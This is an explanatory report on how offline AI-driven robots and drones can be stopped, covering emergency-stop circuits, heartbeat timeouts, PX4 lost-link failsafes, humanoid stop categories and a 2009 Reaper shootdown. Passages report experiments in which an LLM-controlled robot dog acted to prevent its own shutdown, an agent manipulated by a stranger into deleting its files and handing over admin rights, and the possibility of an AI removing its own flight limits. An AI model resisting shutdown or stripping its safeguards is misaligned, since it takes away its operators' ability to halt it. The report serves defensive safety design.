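# Stopping AI-run robots and drones that have no network connection

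## Why a machine without a network is hard to stop

Edge deployment means running an AI model on a computer inside the machine it controls rather than on a distant server. This lets a robot, drone or vehicle operate in a mine, under the sea, or on a battlefield where the enemy is jamming its radio. It can also keep running when the people responsible for it want it to stop, because the usual ways of shutting down an AI system act on a server or the connection to it, and an edge machine may need neither. Operators are left with a few devices, mostly invented for machinery without AI, such as buttons, radio commands, timers and circuits that cut power to a motor.

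### What a provider can do from a data centre

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). Bloomberg Law reported the next day that all customers had lost access (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Service resumed worldwide on July 1. Customers played no part in this because they had only sent requests to servers and had never held the models. Anthropic had nothing to collect from them, and they could not keep the models running.

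That was a company switching off its own product, which is about the easiest way to stop an AI. Stopping one that is misbehaving is more complicated, even in a data centre. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that a strong AI system runs across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop it. Perez counts six places where someone can halt an AI agent (a system that takes actions through software tools): the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, their processors, and the power supply. Different firms control different places, and work can continue at one after a halt at another.

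When an agent runs on a drone, the six sites are reduced to a single machine. A battery replaces the power company, and the cloud operator no longer has a role, nor, usually, does the firm that made the model. The agent is simpler to stop in one respect, because a hosted program can start again on another server, whereas cutting a single drone's power stops the agent entirely. However, somebody has to be able to reach the drone to do this.

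The developer also cannot take the model back, because anyone with a copy of its weights (the numbers that training produces) and a suitable computer can run it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says models with published weights "cannot be recalled". *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that if a dangerous model escapes and is small enough to run on computers nobody monitors, preventing its use could become effectively impossible. Authorities can still intervene in large-scale use, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), because running an open-weight model at scale takes specialised chips, typically in central clusters. That seems right for a service with millions of users, but it helps very little with a robot, which needs only one copy on one small computer.

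*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) shows the same gap in its grades for the tools a government might use for a coordinated halt. Controls inside data centres, such as kill switches for chips, get a "high" readiness grade, meaning that they face no technological hurdle. Controls on consumer computers get a "low", the grade for ideas that have no working prototype. A drone's computer is much more like a consumer computer than a data centre, though it is not quite a consumer product.

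Accident records suggest that this problem already occurs in practice. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80 percent of those, nobody stopped the system. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody could usually have intervened but had no clear authority to do so. With vehicles and robots, the technical means of stopping them was mostly missing. Incident reports can omit a means of stopping that existed but went unused, which makes the exact share uncertain but is less likely to explain the difference between the two groups.

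### Capable models already run on board

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that turns images and instructions into a robot's movements, and recommended it for places with "intermittent or zero connectivity". Its successor, On-Device 2, came out in July 2026. Developers can adapt it to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, lists its status as "trusted testers", so few people have it yet.

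The same release includes a safe-stop feature, in which the AI detects when a person comes too close and stops the robot. Parada credits that feature to a different model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which handles planning and is available to developers through Google's online AI Studio. Someone building a robot to work offline therefore cannot assume that the on-board model includes the online model's safety functions.

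Drones have gone further. The Swedish company Scaleout describes a drone, the Airolit S1, that does everything from first spotting an object to intercepting it on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer on the aircraft. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, an account of a winter 2026 demonstration with the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, describes on-board software that also ranks the targets. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, reported that Scaleout's attack drones need no human input and use "zero external comms". Scaleout itself claims only that the drone does not rely on "continuous radio links". The difference matters for stopping it, because a drone that listens for a few seconds every minute can still receive an order to turn back. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, noted that the Swedish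 drone still relied on a map that a human had drawn.

At the upper end of the same product line, NVIDIA says that its Jetson Thor computer runs the open-weight Mistral 3 models at 52 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* estimates that systems as capable as today's frontier AI are at least one to three years from fitting on most drones. Until then, militaries must choose between a large model on outside computers, which makes better decisions but depends on a link that an enemy can jam, and a small model on the drone, which is less capable but doesn't need that link. An army that chooses the small model to avoid jamming may also give up its own means of calling the drone off.

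### Four ways a stop can come about

A stop is only useful if it leaves the machine in a safe state, meaning the condition it should be in after stopping. An electric heater that tips over reaches its safe state by switching itself off. A drone that switches off in the air falls, so its safe state is usually on the ground after a controlled landing. Perez explains that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can also be dangerous, because it can cause the leak or runaway reaction that the operators feared. The EU's AI Act requires that a person can bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but does not define one. If a machine will be out of contact, someone has to decide what its safe state is before it leaves, because nobody can choose for it later.

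There are four ways to bring the machine to that state. A person touches it, a command arrives by radio, a rule on board fires, or a permission runs out. Only the radio command needs a link at the moment of stopping. (A link here is the radio or cable connection over which a person can send the machine commands.)

Stopping the machine by hand requires someone close enough to touch it, who could press an emergency stop, a control that halts dangerous motion at once, or pull out the battery. The strongest form of physical control is a hardware interlock, a circuit or part that prevents motion whatever the software commands. A microwave oven has a similar device that breaks the circuit when the door opens, so the oven cannot heat with the door open, whatever the timer setting.

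People within reach of a stop button do not always press it. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders that the buttons were there. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Similar training can help people stop a robot in a warehouse, but not a drone ten kilometres away, because no one is within reach of it.

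A machine with no internet connection may still be able to receive radio commands from a distance. A robot running On-Device 2 in a basement could carry a simple receiver for a handheld stop control, though range, walls and jamming all limit this method. Designers must also decide whose commands the machine should accept, because a stop control is a weakness if strangers can use it. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

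Onboard rules cover cases in which nobody can reach the machine in person or contact it remotely. Designers set conditions in advance, such as a low battery, a map boundary or a person standing too close, and the machine checks for them as it operates. A lost-link rule sets what the machine does when it loses contact, which it often detects when a regular "still here" message, called a heartbeat, doesn't arrive. Another very common rule uses a watchdog, a timer that resets or halts the computer unless the software keeps signalling that it is working. This is why a home router can freeze at night and be running again by morning. A watchdog detects software that has hung, but not software that is still running and steering the robot into a wall.

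Finally, a machine can carry an expiring licence, a signed permission to run that lapses unless someone renews it. The licence can lapse without a network link, but renewing it requires either a link or a visit from somebody with a cable. Suppose the licence lasts *T* hours and the machine's ordinary work can keep it out of contact for up to *G* hours. *T* has to be longer than *G*, or the machine will sometimes halt in the middle of a job. But if its controllers decide to stop it just after a renewal and cannot reach it in any other way, they must wait the full *T* hours. The worst-case delay is therefore always longer than the longest time out of contact that the job requires. A lost-link rule has much the same limit, because it has to allow for every ordinary gap in reception before it triggers. The wait might be an acceptable second or two for a warehouse robot, but it is more than a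 week for a submarine that surfaces once a week.

### Three parties who may defeat a stop

Tamper resistance is how hard it is for someone, or for the AI itself, to disable or alter a mechanism. It depends on who is tampering, just as a childproof cap stops a three-year-old but not the child's parents. An outside attacker, the machine's operator or owner, and the AI itself have different access and aims, so a stop mechanism that resists one of them may not resist another.

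*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) grades twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use. Fifteen of them use technology that a major provider already has in production, but this readiness holds only if the organisation running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium skill. None of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state running the model. The grades also describe models on commercial providers' servers, and many of the mechanisms become less effective once the model runs on somebody's own hardware.

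An outside attacker starts with the least access, but sometimes that is enough. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the controllers that were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The standard defence against forged radio orders is to sign each command with a cryptographic code showing that it came from a holder of the right key. An attacker may also want to cause a stop rather than prevent one. Jamming a delivery drone's radio can trigger its lost-link rule, and even a well-designed rule will then work as intended at a moment the attacker chose.

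The owner is in most respects harder to defend against, having the machine, the keys, and as much time as they need. Signed commands don't protect against someone who holds the signing key. Software can't override a hardware interlock, but the owner may open the casing around it. Owners and manufacturers can have commercial reasons to work around a limit. Volkswagen's managers and engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests, and Perez uses this example to point out that they were responsible for the scheme, not the cars. An AI model adds another weakness because owners who hold its weights can train it further, and Ansari notes that such training removes safeguards that exist only inside the model.

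Until recently, a machine had no means of working against its own off switch. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports an experiment with a robot dog controlled by a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers told it to patrol a room that contained a big red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN". In 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model acted to prevent the shutdown after seeing a person press the button. With only ten real trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. In simulation, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made the behaviour rarer but did not end it.

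Researchers disagree about what such results mean. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a paper from Google DeepMind, which also makes the Gemini robots, examines an earlier, purely virtual test by Palisade. It concludes that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and that the resistance vanished once the prompt clearly put shutdown first. This is good evidence against a survival instinct, though the motive matters little to someone standing next to a robot that will not stop. It is weaker evidence that careful wording solves the problem. Perez cites a study of thirteen models in which most became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was moved into the system prompt, the standing orders that rank above a user's requests. He also cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which resistance to shutdown was among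 the rarest kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16 percent.

Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls the AI cannot alter, disable or get around. He places them at the ordinary program that carries out the model's output, because the output has no effect until that program acts on it. On a hosted system, people can halt the program by closing an account or cutting a connection. A robot working alone has no account to close, so the nearest equivalent place for a control is the wiring between its computer and its motors.

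## A rescue robot's emergency stop

Athena is a tracked robot that a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt built to search damaged buildings. It weighs 50 kg, drives at up to 1.5 metres per second, climbs stairs, and has an arm that can open doors and turn valves. Its navigation software and the neural networks that recognise objects run on two computers inside the robot. In *Athena*, Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) published the design down to the circuit-board files, including those for the emergency stop, so anyone can trace what happens after somebody presses the button.

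### From the button to the motors

A separate circuit board between Athena's batteries and its motors holds electronic power switches, each of which passes current only while its "enable" input is on. A microcontroller, a one-chip computer running a small fixed program, normally sets this input, but the wire to the input also runs through push-buttons on the robot's arm. Pressing any of these buttons shuts off the motors even if the microcontroller has crashed.

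The button cuts current to the motors without involving the two main computers, so the robot stops even if they keep sending movement commands. This is particularly useful when testing AI software, because a person can stop the robot without knowing whether the model has misread the scene, frozen, or learned the wrong thing in training.

To stop Athena from a distance, Fabian and colleagues built a handheld sender and a matching receiver from about €83 of parts. The motors can run only while the receiver holds one of the microcontroller's inputs at a high voltage. The sender reports its state 20 times a second over two short-range radio methods (Bluetooth Low Energy and ESP-NOW) and about nine times a second over a slower third method, LoRa. If none of these heartbeat reports arrives by any of the three methods for 300 milliseconds, the motors lose power. The sender transmits any change,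 such as a press of the stop button, immediately instead of waiting for the next report.

The radio stop is slightly less independent than the button on the arm because it relies on software in the sender, the receiver and the stop board, though these programs are small and separate from the AI. Anyone close enough to reach the button can still use it as a backup.

An AI model running on Athena's main computers therefore has no command that would restore power while somebody holds the wired circuit open. However, an owner who builds the robot from the public files can leave out the stop board. Fabian and colleagues meant the board to protect people during experiments, and those people have good reason to keep it working.

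### Power off at once, or after braking

Engineers sort machine stops into three categories, which come from EN 60204-1, a European standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1* defines them briefly:

- Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately, whatever the machine is doing.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, then cuts it.
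- Category 2 brakes under control and leaves the power on afterwards.

According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, category 2 is for changing between operating modes and may not be used as an emergency stop. If a machine's power is on, its software can start it moving again.

Athena's wired button and its radio timeout both work like a category 0 stop. The handheld sender also has a "soft" stop that leaves the power on, which is closer to category 2. Cutting the power is sensible for a tracked robot on a level floor, because the robot rolls to a halt and stays upright. It is less clear where the robot would end up if the power were cut on a 45-degree staircase, which Athena can climb. Fabian and colleagues timed the stop's electronics but did not measure how far the robot travelled.

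A Category 1 stop suits machines that need to brake or put something down before losing power, but it depends on the motor controller working briefly after the stop is triggered. wenglor's definition includes a delay before the power goes off. If a separate timer controls that delay, a faulty controller can interfere with the braking but cannot keep the motors running indefinitely.

### Five thousand switchings

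To test the remote stop, Fabian and colleagues connected the sender to the stop board's power output so that the sender could measure how long each command took to take effect. They switched the stop on and off a thousand times in each of five situations.

| Situation | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 m | 8 ± 3 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ± 5 ms | 113 ms |
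| Through a closed glass door, 12 m | 8 ± 4 ms | 62 ms |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ± 29 ms | 128 ms |
| Clear view, 12 m, LoRa only | 249 ± 4 ms | 268 ms |

They reported no failures. If all 5,000 switchings worked, the true failure rate under these conditions is probably below about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700. At top speed Athena travels about a centimetre in 8 ms and 40 cm in 268 ms, so in most of the situations the person's reaction time would add more to the stopping distance than the radio would.

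The delays are the times power took to come back on after the stop was released. Cuts were not timed because the measuring circuit held its voltage for a while afterwards, which would have blurred the result. A stop command travels by the same route and should take about as long to arrive, but the motors then need time to slow down. All the tests were done at 12 metres or less. Fabian and colleagues give the range as about 20 metres with obstacles in the way and over 70 metres without, and the table doesn't show how the stop behaves near those limits.

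### How long to wait for a missing message

The 300 ms limit is a compromise between stopping too late and stopping for no reason, since radio messages get lost all the time.

Suppose a simpler remote sends ten heartbeats a second over one radio. With a 300 ms limit, three losses in a row stop the robot. If each message has the same chance *p* of getting lost, independently of the others, the average number of messages before *n* losses in a row is 1/*p* + 1/*p*² + … + 1/*p*ⁿ. With 10 percent losses and *n* = 3, this is 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 messages, or a false stop about every two minutes. With 1 percent losses it is 1,010,100 messages, or about 28 hours. A longer limit makes false stops much rarer, but the robot goes further before it halts:

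| Limit | Losses in a row | Distance at 1.5 m/s | False stop at 1% loss | False stop at 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 3 | 45 cm | every 28 hours | every 2 minutes |
| 500 ms | 5 | 75 cm | every 32 years | every 3 hours |
| 1 second | 10 | 1.5 m | practically never | every 35 years |

The distances exclude braking, and they matter only when the radio has failed. While messages are getting through, a press of the button takes effect within milliseconds under any of the three limits. If the link is dead, the press has no effect and the robot keeps driving until the limit expires. An extra metre may be acceptable in an empty laboratory, but a car at 50 km/h covers about four metres in 300 ms and fourteen in a second.

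Real message losses are not independent, so these figures are too optimistic about a one-second limit. A robot that drives behind a thick wall can lose every message for several seconds, and a one-second limit will then stop it just as a 300 ms limit would. Sending messages more often, such as Athena's 20 a second, would stretch the two minutes to about 15 hours on a single radio with 10 percent independent losses, but the robot would still stop behind the wall.

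### A kill switch that ignores silence

The US Army Research Laboratory tests groups of drones that fly together. It used to assign one operator and one safety observer to each drone, which becomes impractical as the groups grow. *Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a box of switches that lets one person disable any of eight drones, or all of them at once if it isn't clear which one is misbehaving.

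Each drone carries a small unit with its own radio, microcontroller and battery. When it receives a kill command, the unit opens a relay (an electrically controlled switch) and cuts power to the flight controller, the computer that keeps the drone in the air. The unit works even if the flight controller has failed. The drone then crashes. Marshall and Everson accept the crash because a drone that leaves the test area could hurt people or end up with someone who shouldn't have it.

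Like Athena's remote, the system has a heartbeat, which the ground station sends about seven times a second. After 15 missed replies, a little over two seconds, a light goes out on the operator's panel, but the drone keeps flying. The relay also stays closed if the unit's own battery dies.

The field test shows why this was a reasonable decision. Marshall and Everson put one of the units in a truck and drove it up to 664 metres away. The kill command still worked within a fraction of a second, but the heartbeat dropped out several times, for up to a few seconds, until they adjusted the antenna. Under Athena's rule, each of the longer gaps would have stopped the machine. A tracked robot can wait for the signal to return, but a drone stopped this way would have crashed.

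The switch is least dependable in the situation it was built for, because a drone that is flying away is leaving radio range, and the operator cannot bring it down once the link is lost. Jamming would have a similar effect on a drone, but it would make Athena stop. Drones usually carry a separate rule for what to do when they lose the link.

How quickly a machine stops also depends on where the relay cuts the circuit. In a test with a drone on the ground and its rotors turning, the flight controller lost power almost at once, but the rotors kept spinning for about 2.5 seconds because the motors' speed controllers had a separate supply. Marshall and Everson thought this delay was probably acceptable. Athena's board avoids it by cutting the supply to the motors. The Army team had not yet tried the switch on a drone in flight, and it left a "soft kill" that would allow a controlled landing for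 later.

### Spot sits down first

Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot has a physical stop button at its rear that cuts motor power, as DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* describes. It also has a software stop that works over a communication link, which Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* explains. One or more programs, running for instance on an operator's tablet, must check in with the robot at set intervals. Each time, the robot issues a new challenge that the program must answer, so a frozen program that keeps repeating an old message fails the check. If a program misses its deadline, the motors lose power.

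The operator's program can choose between two kinds of stop. "Cut" removes power immediately, like a category 0 stop. "Settle then cut" makes Spot try to halt and sit down before the power goes off, like a category 1 stop. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that cutting the power abruptly makes the robot drop, and recommends "settle then cut" where possible.

A robot on tracks or four wheels has a wide base and stays upright without help from its motors. A standing leg has hip and knee joints that would fold under the robot's weight if the motors didn't hold them. A two-legged robot must also keep moving its feet and body to stay balanced over its narrow base. Cutting power to the motors removes both support and balance.

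Spot can usually avoid falling by sitting down before it shuts off, but this requires working software, sensors and motors. If its control program has failed, Spot may not be able to sit, and the only remaining option is an abrupt stop that makes it drop.

### Humanoids that fall when the power goes

The drop is more serious for a humanoid. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg and warns that one could trap a toddler or an elderly person if it fell. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it.

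Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says that the third-generation Digit, the company's warehouse humanoid, at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but a communication fault made Digit fall over. Its engineers moved the controller on board, where it can step in if the main software fails, and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this stop keeps the power on after someone presses the button until the robot can halt without falling. Agility still did not consider Digit safe enough for people to work beside, and kept every Digit at customers' sites behind barriers.

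In September 2026 the company unveiled a fifth generation, Digit 5, that is supposed to work without them. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that Digit 5 watches for people and moves away, stops or sits down when they approach. Sitting is a good safe state for a humanoid because it has less far to fall if the power then fails. This protection depends on an on-board computer to detect people.

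Existing standards fit these machines badly. Most require that a stop create no new hazards, but a humanoid in mid-stride may need to take another step or throw out an arm to avoid falling, and either movement could hit someone. Prather and Keller also see a problem with how standards measure reliability. Engineers normally rate a safety function by how many dangerous failures to expect per hour, which works for a relay because it is either sound or broken. But a humanoid with no broken parts can still fall during a stop if someone presses the button while it is turning on one foot. Prather and Keller therefore prefer to measure how often a stop succeeds in realistic conditions, as makers of autonomous vehicles do with comparable functions. In September 2025 there was no standard test for this.

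ISO, the international standards organisation, is developing a safety standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1. By June 2026 it had reached committee draft, a stage at which experts can still change it. The draft covers robots that need active control to balance and "could become unstable in the absence of power", but only in workplaces closed to the public. Robots in homes and shops fall under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, whose revision was further along, in the final approval phase. Both standards are voluntary, though Agility notes that a new EU machinery regulation takes effect in early 2027.

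Researchers are trying to predict whether a stop will work before the robot attempts it. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls a robot's state safely stoppable if a fixed fallback controller is likely enough to bring the robot from there to a stable position without a fall or other dangerous state along the way. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a robot with so many joints and changing contacts with the ground, so the method trains a neural network on simulated stops to estimate it. The network can run continuously and trigger the fallback before the robot reaches a state where it can no longer stop safely.

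*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a plan for when it is too late for a normal stop. The robot uses two estimates of whether a normal stop would work, one learned from how past stops turned out and the other based on the physics of its position and movement. It attempts the stop only if both estimates are favourable. Otherwise it switches to a controlled fall, in which its joints resist bending so that it sinks to the ground more slowly.

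A learned stop is probably better for bystanders than a plain power cut, but it loses much of what made Athena's button trustworthy. Pressing Athena's button opens a circuit, which an engineer can check with a meter. On a humanoid with a learned stop, the button starts another neural network, which may misjudge the situation. Agility's separate safety controller partly addresses this by keeping the decision to stop out of the main software, but the robot still needs working motors and a program that can keep it balanced to stop without falling.

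### When the robot leaves radio range

A heartbeat stop also keeps a robot within radio range. Athena's remote reaches about 20 metres through obstacles. In a collapsed building, with the remote connected, the robot would halt soon after getting deep enough to be useful, and somebody would have to go in to fetch it. A stronger radio would extend the range, but a robot meant to work alone will eventually go beyond it.

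Developers who want more autonomy therefore relax the heartbeat, as happened with Spot, a commercial robot. According to its documentation, up to software release 3.2 the motors would not start unless at least one program was checking in, though the deadline for checking in could be as long as 65,530 seconds, or just over 18 hours. Since release 3.3, the robot can run without any check-ins.

In their place, Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* offers a set of optional timed responses to a lost link. In one example, Spot logs the silence after 10 seconds, starts walking back along its route after 15, cuts motor power after 25 and shuts down completely after 60. This gives a robot that has gone out of range a chance to return before it stops, which Athena's 300 ms limit doesn't allow. But the programs that connect to Spot can add or remove these responses at any time, so the protection depends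 on which programs the operator gives that permission. An AI steering the robot can remove its own time limit if it has the same permission.

A Spot with no such response can keep working after it loses its connection. Anyone who wants to stop it then has to catch up with it and press the button on its rear.

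## What drones do when the radio link goes silent

A drone that loses contact in the air uses up its battery or fuel while it waits for the link to return, so whoever sets it up must decide beforehand where it should go and how it should come down. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, shows how these lost-link rules work. An autopilot is the program on the flight controller that keeps a drone level and steers it along a route. PX4 can fly a drone without an AI model, but it can also take orders from one running on a second computer.

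### From the last message to the landing

A PX4 drone can have two links to the ground. One carries the pilot's stick movements from a handheld remote control. The other, the data link, connects the drone to a ground station, typically a laptop or tablet showing a map. In PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, each link has its own timeout and response, so a drone can react to the loss of one while the other still works.

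Suppose a pilot is steering a drone at 15 metres per second when the remote control goes silent, and the operator has set a timeout of half a second and a hold of five seconds.

1. For half a second the drone keeps following the last stick position it received, and travels 7.5 metres.
2. PX4 then treats control as lost and puts the drone into Hold. A multicopter (a drone that several upright rotors keep in the air) hovers, while a fixed-wing drone circles.
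3. The drone waits five seconds for the link to return. If it does, the pilot can take over by switching to another flight mode, but moving the sticks has no effect.
4. If nobody takes over, the drone carries out the action that the operator chose beforehand, such as flying home.

Athena's single time limit had to balance a quick stop against false alarms. PX4 divides this between two time limits, a timeout and a hold. The timeout has to be short because the drone is flying on an outdated command until the timeout expires. The hold can be much longer because the drone hovers during it, which is fairly safe. PX4 suggests lengthening the hold for long-range flights, where the signal comes and goes.

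The operator can choose from five actions, listed here from mildest to most severe, or disable the response altogether:

| Action | What the drone does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hovers or circles | A position estimate and enough power to stay up |
| Return | Flies to its home position | A position estimate, a clear path and enough power to get there |
| Land | Descends where it is | A height estimate and suitable ground below |
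| Disarm | Stops its motors immediately | Nothing, but it falls |
| Flight termination | Turns off all controllers and moves every output to a preset position | A parachute, if it is to come down gently |

Flight termination means deliberately ending a flight to protect people below. According to PX4's *Parameter Reference*, termination turns off the motors, centres the control surfaces and releases any parachute, unless the operator changes the presets. Because termination is so dangerous, a software switch blocks it by default. To have the drone terminate its flight when it crosses a map boundary, the operator must select that action and unlock the switch.

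A drone in Hold hovers indefinitely, so it needs another rule to bring it down. By default, PX4 sends the drone home when it estimates that the battery has just enough charge left for the trip. Operators commonly add three battery levels, which trigger a warning, a return and an immediate landing. A warning alone gives little protection once the link is gone, because it can't reach the ground.

### When several things fail at once

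If two faults call for different actions, PX4 takes the more severe one. For example, if the operator has chosen Return for a lost remote control and Land for a lost data link, and both links fail, the drone lands. This makes the drone's behaviour predictable but not always safe, because a drone over a lake would land in the water even if it had enough battery to fly home.

A drone that also loses satellite positioning has even fewer options, because it cannot fly home without knowing where it is. PX4 detects the loss of a usable position estimate in two ways. It measures the time since any sensor last provided useful data on position or speed, and on a hovering drone it also checks whether the estimated position error has grown too large. Without satellite data, a camera that tracks the ground or an airspeed sensor can keep the estimate usable for a while.

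When the position estimate fails, a multicopter switches to a mode that holds its height but lets the wind carry it sideways. If it has no height estimate either, it switches to one that only keeps it level. Both modes depend on a pilot at the controls, so they don't help if the remote control has also lost contact. PX4's *Safety*, an older manual, describes a setting for that situation that makes the drone land if it has a height estimate and otherwise terminate the flight. More recent PX4 release notes describe an option to terminate the flight instead of descending without position data, and recommend it for unpiloted drones that carry a parachute.

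A fixed-wing drone without a position fix circles at a constant bank angle for a set time in case the signal returns, then lands or terminates the flight. The circle drifts with the wind, by about 600 metres per minute in a wind of 10 metres per second, so the drone may no longer be over the area the operator intended.

PX4 version 1.18 added a check that counts the working satellite receivers and compares the positions they report. A mismatch can reveal a problem before the drone loses track of its position altogether.

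### What a watchdog can detect

All these rules are part of the autopilot, so they do nothing if the autopilot freezes. A watchdog can then restart the flight controller.

But if a multicopter's motors stop during the restart, it falls nearly 20 metres in two seconds. A restart is therefore a poor safe state for a drone near the ground, and designers may prefer separate hardware that can respond when the main computer fails. PX4 can terminate the flight if the main flight computer is lost, though the software switch described above also blocks this by default.

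An autopilot that is running normally but has the wrong destination will not trigger its watchdog.

PX4 also has a failure detector, which checks the aircraft's behaviour instead of the program's. It can respond if the drone tilts past a set angle for 0.3 seconds or if a motor's controller stops reporting for 0.3 seconds. Version 1.18 adds a check for multicopters that sink too far below their intended height. By default, PX4 acts on the detector's findings only if the drone flips during takeoff, in which case it stops the motors. The operator has to enable any other response.

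A drone flying steadily in the wrong direction would pass all of these checks. A geofence is better suited to catching that fault. It is a boundary on a map that triggers an action when the drone crosses it, and the simplest kind is a cylinder around the home position. It works only if the operator has set a boundary and the drone's position estimate is right.

PX4 can also accept a termination signal from a separate device, which the ASTM F3322-18 standard requires. The autopilot is then not the only system that can end the flight.

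### When an AI computer gives the orders

Flight controllers are usually too small to run a large AI model, so the model runs on a second computer, such as the Jetson in Scaleout's drone. In PX4's offboard mode, this computer continuously sends the autopilot commands, such as positions or speeds, and the autopilot controls the motors to carry them out.

If the stream of commands stops, PX4 waits for a set delay, then responds in a way that can depend on whether the drone still has a remote-control link. If it does, the operator can set PX4 to hand control to the pilot or to make the drone hold, return or land. The autopilot is effectively a watchdog for the AI computer and has the same weakness as other watchdogs. It triggers the failsafe if the AI crashes and the commands stop, but not if the AI picks the wrong building and keeps sending commands to fly toward it.

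An operator can set PX4 to ignore the loss of the remote control during offboard flight, and can make similar exceptions for the data link. These exceptions are reasonable for a drone that has to work beyond radio range, but a drone with both will continue under the AI's direction when people can no longer reach it.

The battery and boundary rules can still apply, and they run outside the AI's computer. This is safer than putting every safeguard inside the model, because misreading a scene doesn't change the boundary. The separation depends on permissions. The AI's computer needs to send movement commands but doesn't need to change the autopilot's safety settings. If the designers let it do both, or if the autopilot doesn't authenticate the sender of a command, the AI could in principle remove the limits on its own flight. Boston Dynamics' Spot has the same weakness when the program steering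 it is also allowed to delete its lost-link responses.

### Rules the operator can switch off

Whoever configures a PX4 drone can disable its response to losing either link. Many other protections are off by default, including the limit on total flight time, the minimum battery charge for starting the motors and the response to high wind.

Operators can have good reasons to exempt some flight modes from the failsafe. A survey drone that passes behind a hill several times might never finish its work if it flew home at each interruption. But an exemption can remove more protection than the operator realises. PX4 version 1.17 introduced a mode in which a multicopter keeps cruising at a steady speed after the pilot releases the sticks, and operators can switch off the remote-control failsafe for it. PX4 advises operators who do this to set up the data-link failsafe as well, to avoid "a fly-away".

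The drone software company Auterion offers a setting for places where nobody can send a radio command. In *APX4 3.4.8*, a drone can arm itself (enable its motors) as soon as it has started up and passed its pre-flight checks. Another setting in the same release makes a drone that has lost its link hold where it last received a heartbeat. This is a sensible place to wait because the signal was recently good enough there.

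Some manufacturers build in flight limits that are harder for owners to change. But PX4's code is public, so a builder who finds no suitable setting can change the program itself. A lost-link rule therefore protects much better against accidents than against an operator who doesn't want the drone to stop.

### A Reaper shot down by its own side

Military drones have their own autopilots, but most also follow a stored response when they lose the link. Three US incidents show what can happen when a drone does not come back. They are a poor guide to how often stored responses fail, because a drone that loses its link and flies home as planned rarely makes the news.

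On September 13, 2009, the U.S. Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, so a crewed Air Force plane "took proactive measures" to bring it down, according to the Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. The Reaper hit a mountainside in a remote part of the north. The Air Force had no reports of injuries or damage to civilian property.

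The crewed plane, an F-15E fighter, used a Sidewinder missile. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, this was the first time a human pilot had to shoot down a stray drone. An Air Force spokesman told the magazine that commanders gave the order only after trying every option for regaining control.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) says that the Reaper was heading for Tajikistan and that the missile destroyed its engine. The controller on the ground then regained control at the last minute and deliberately steered the aircraft into the mountain. The article relies on a New York Times report about Pentagon documents that were later leaked. If the account is right, a radio command did end the flight, but only once the aircraft could no longer stay in the air.

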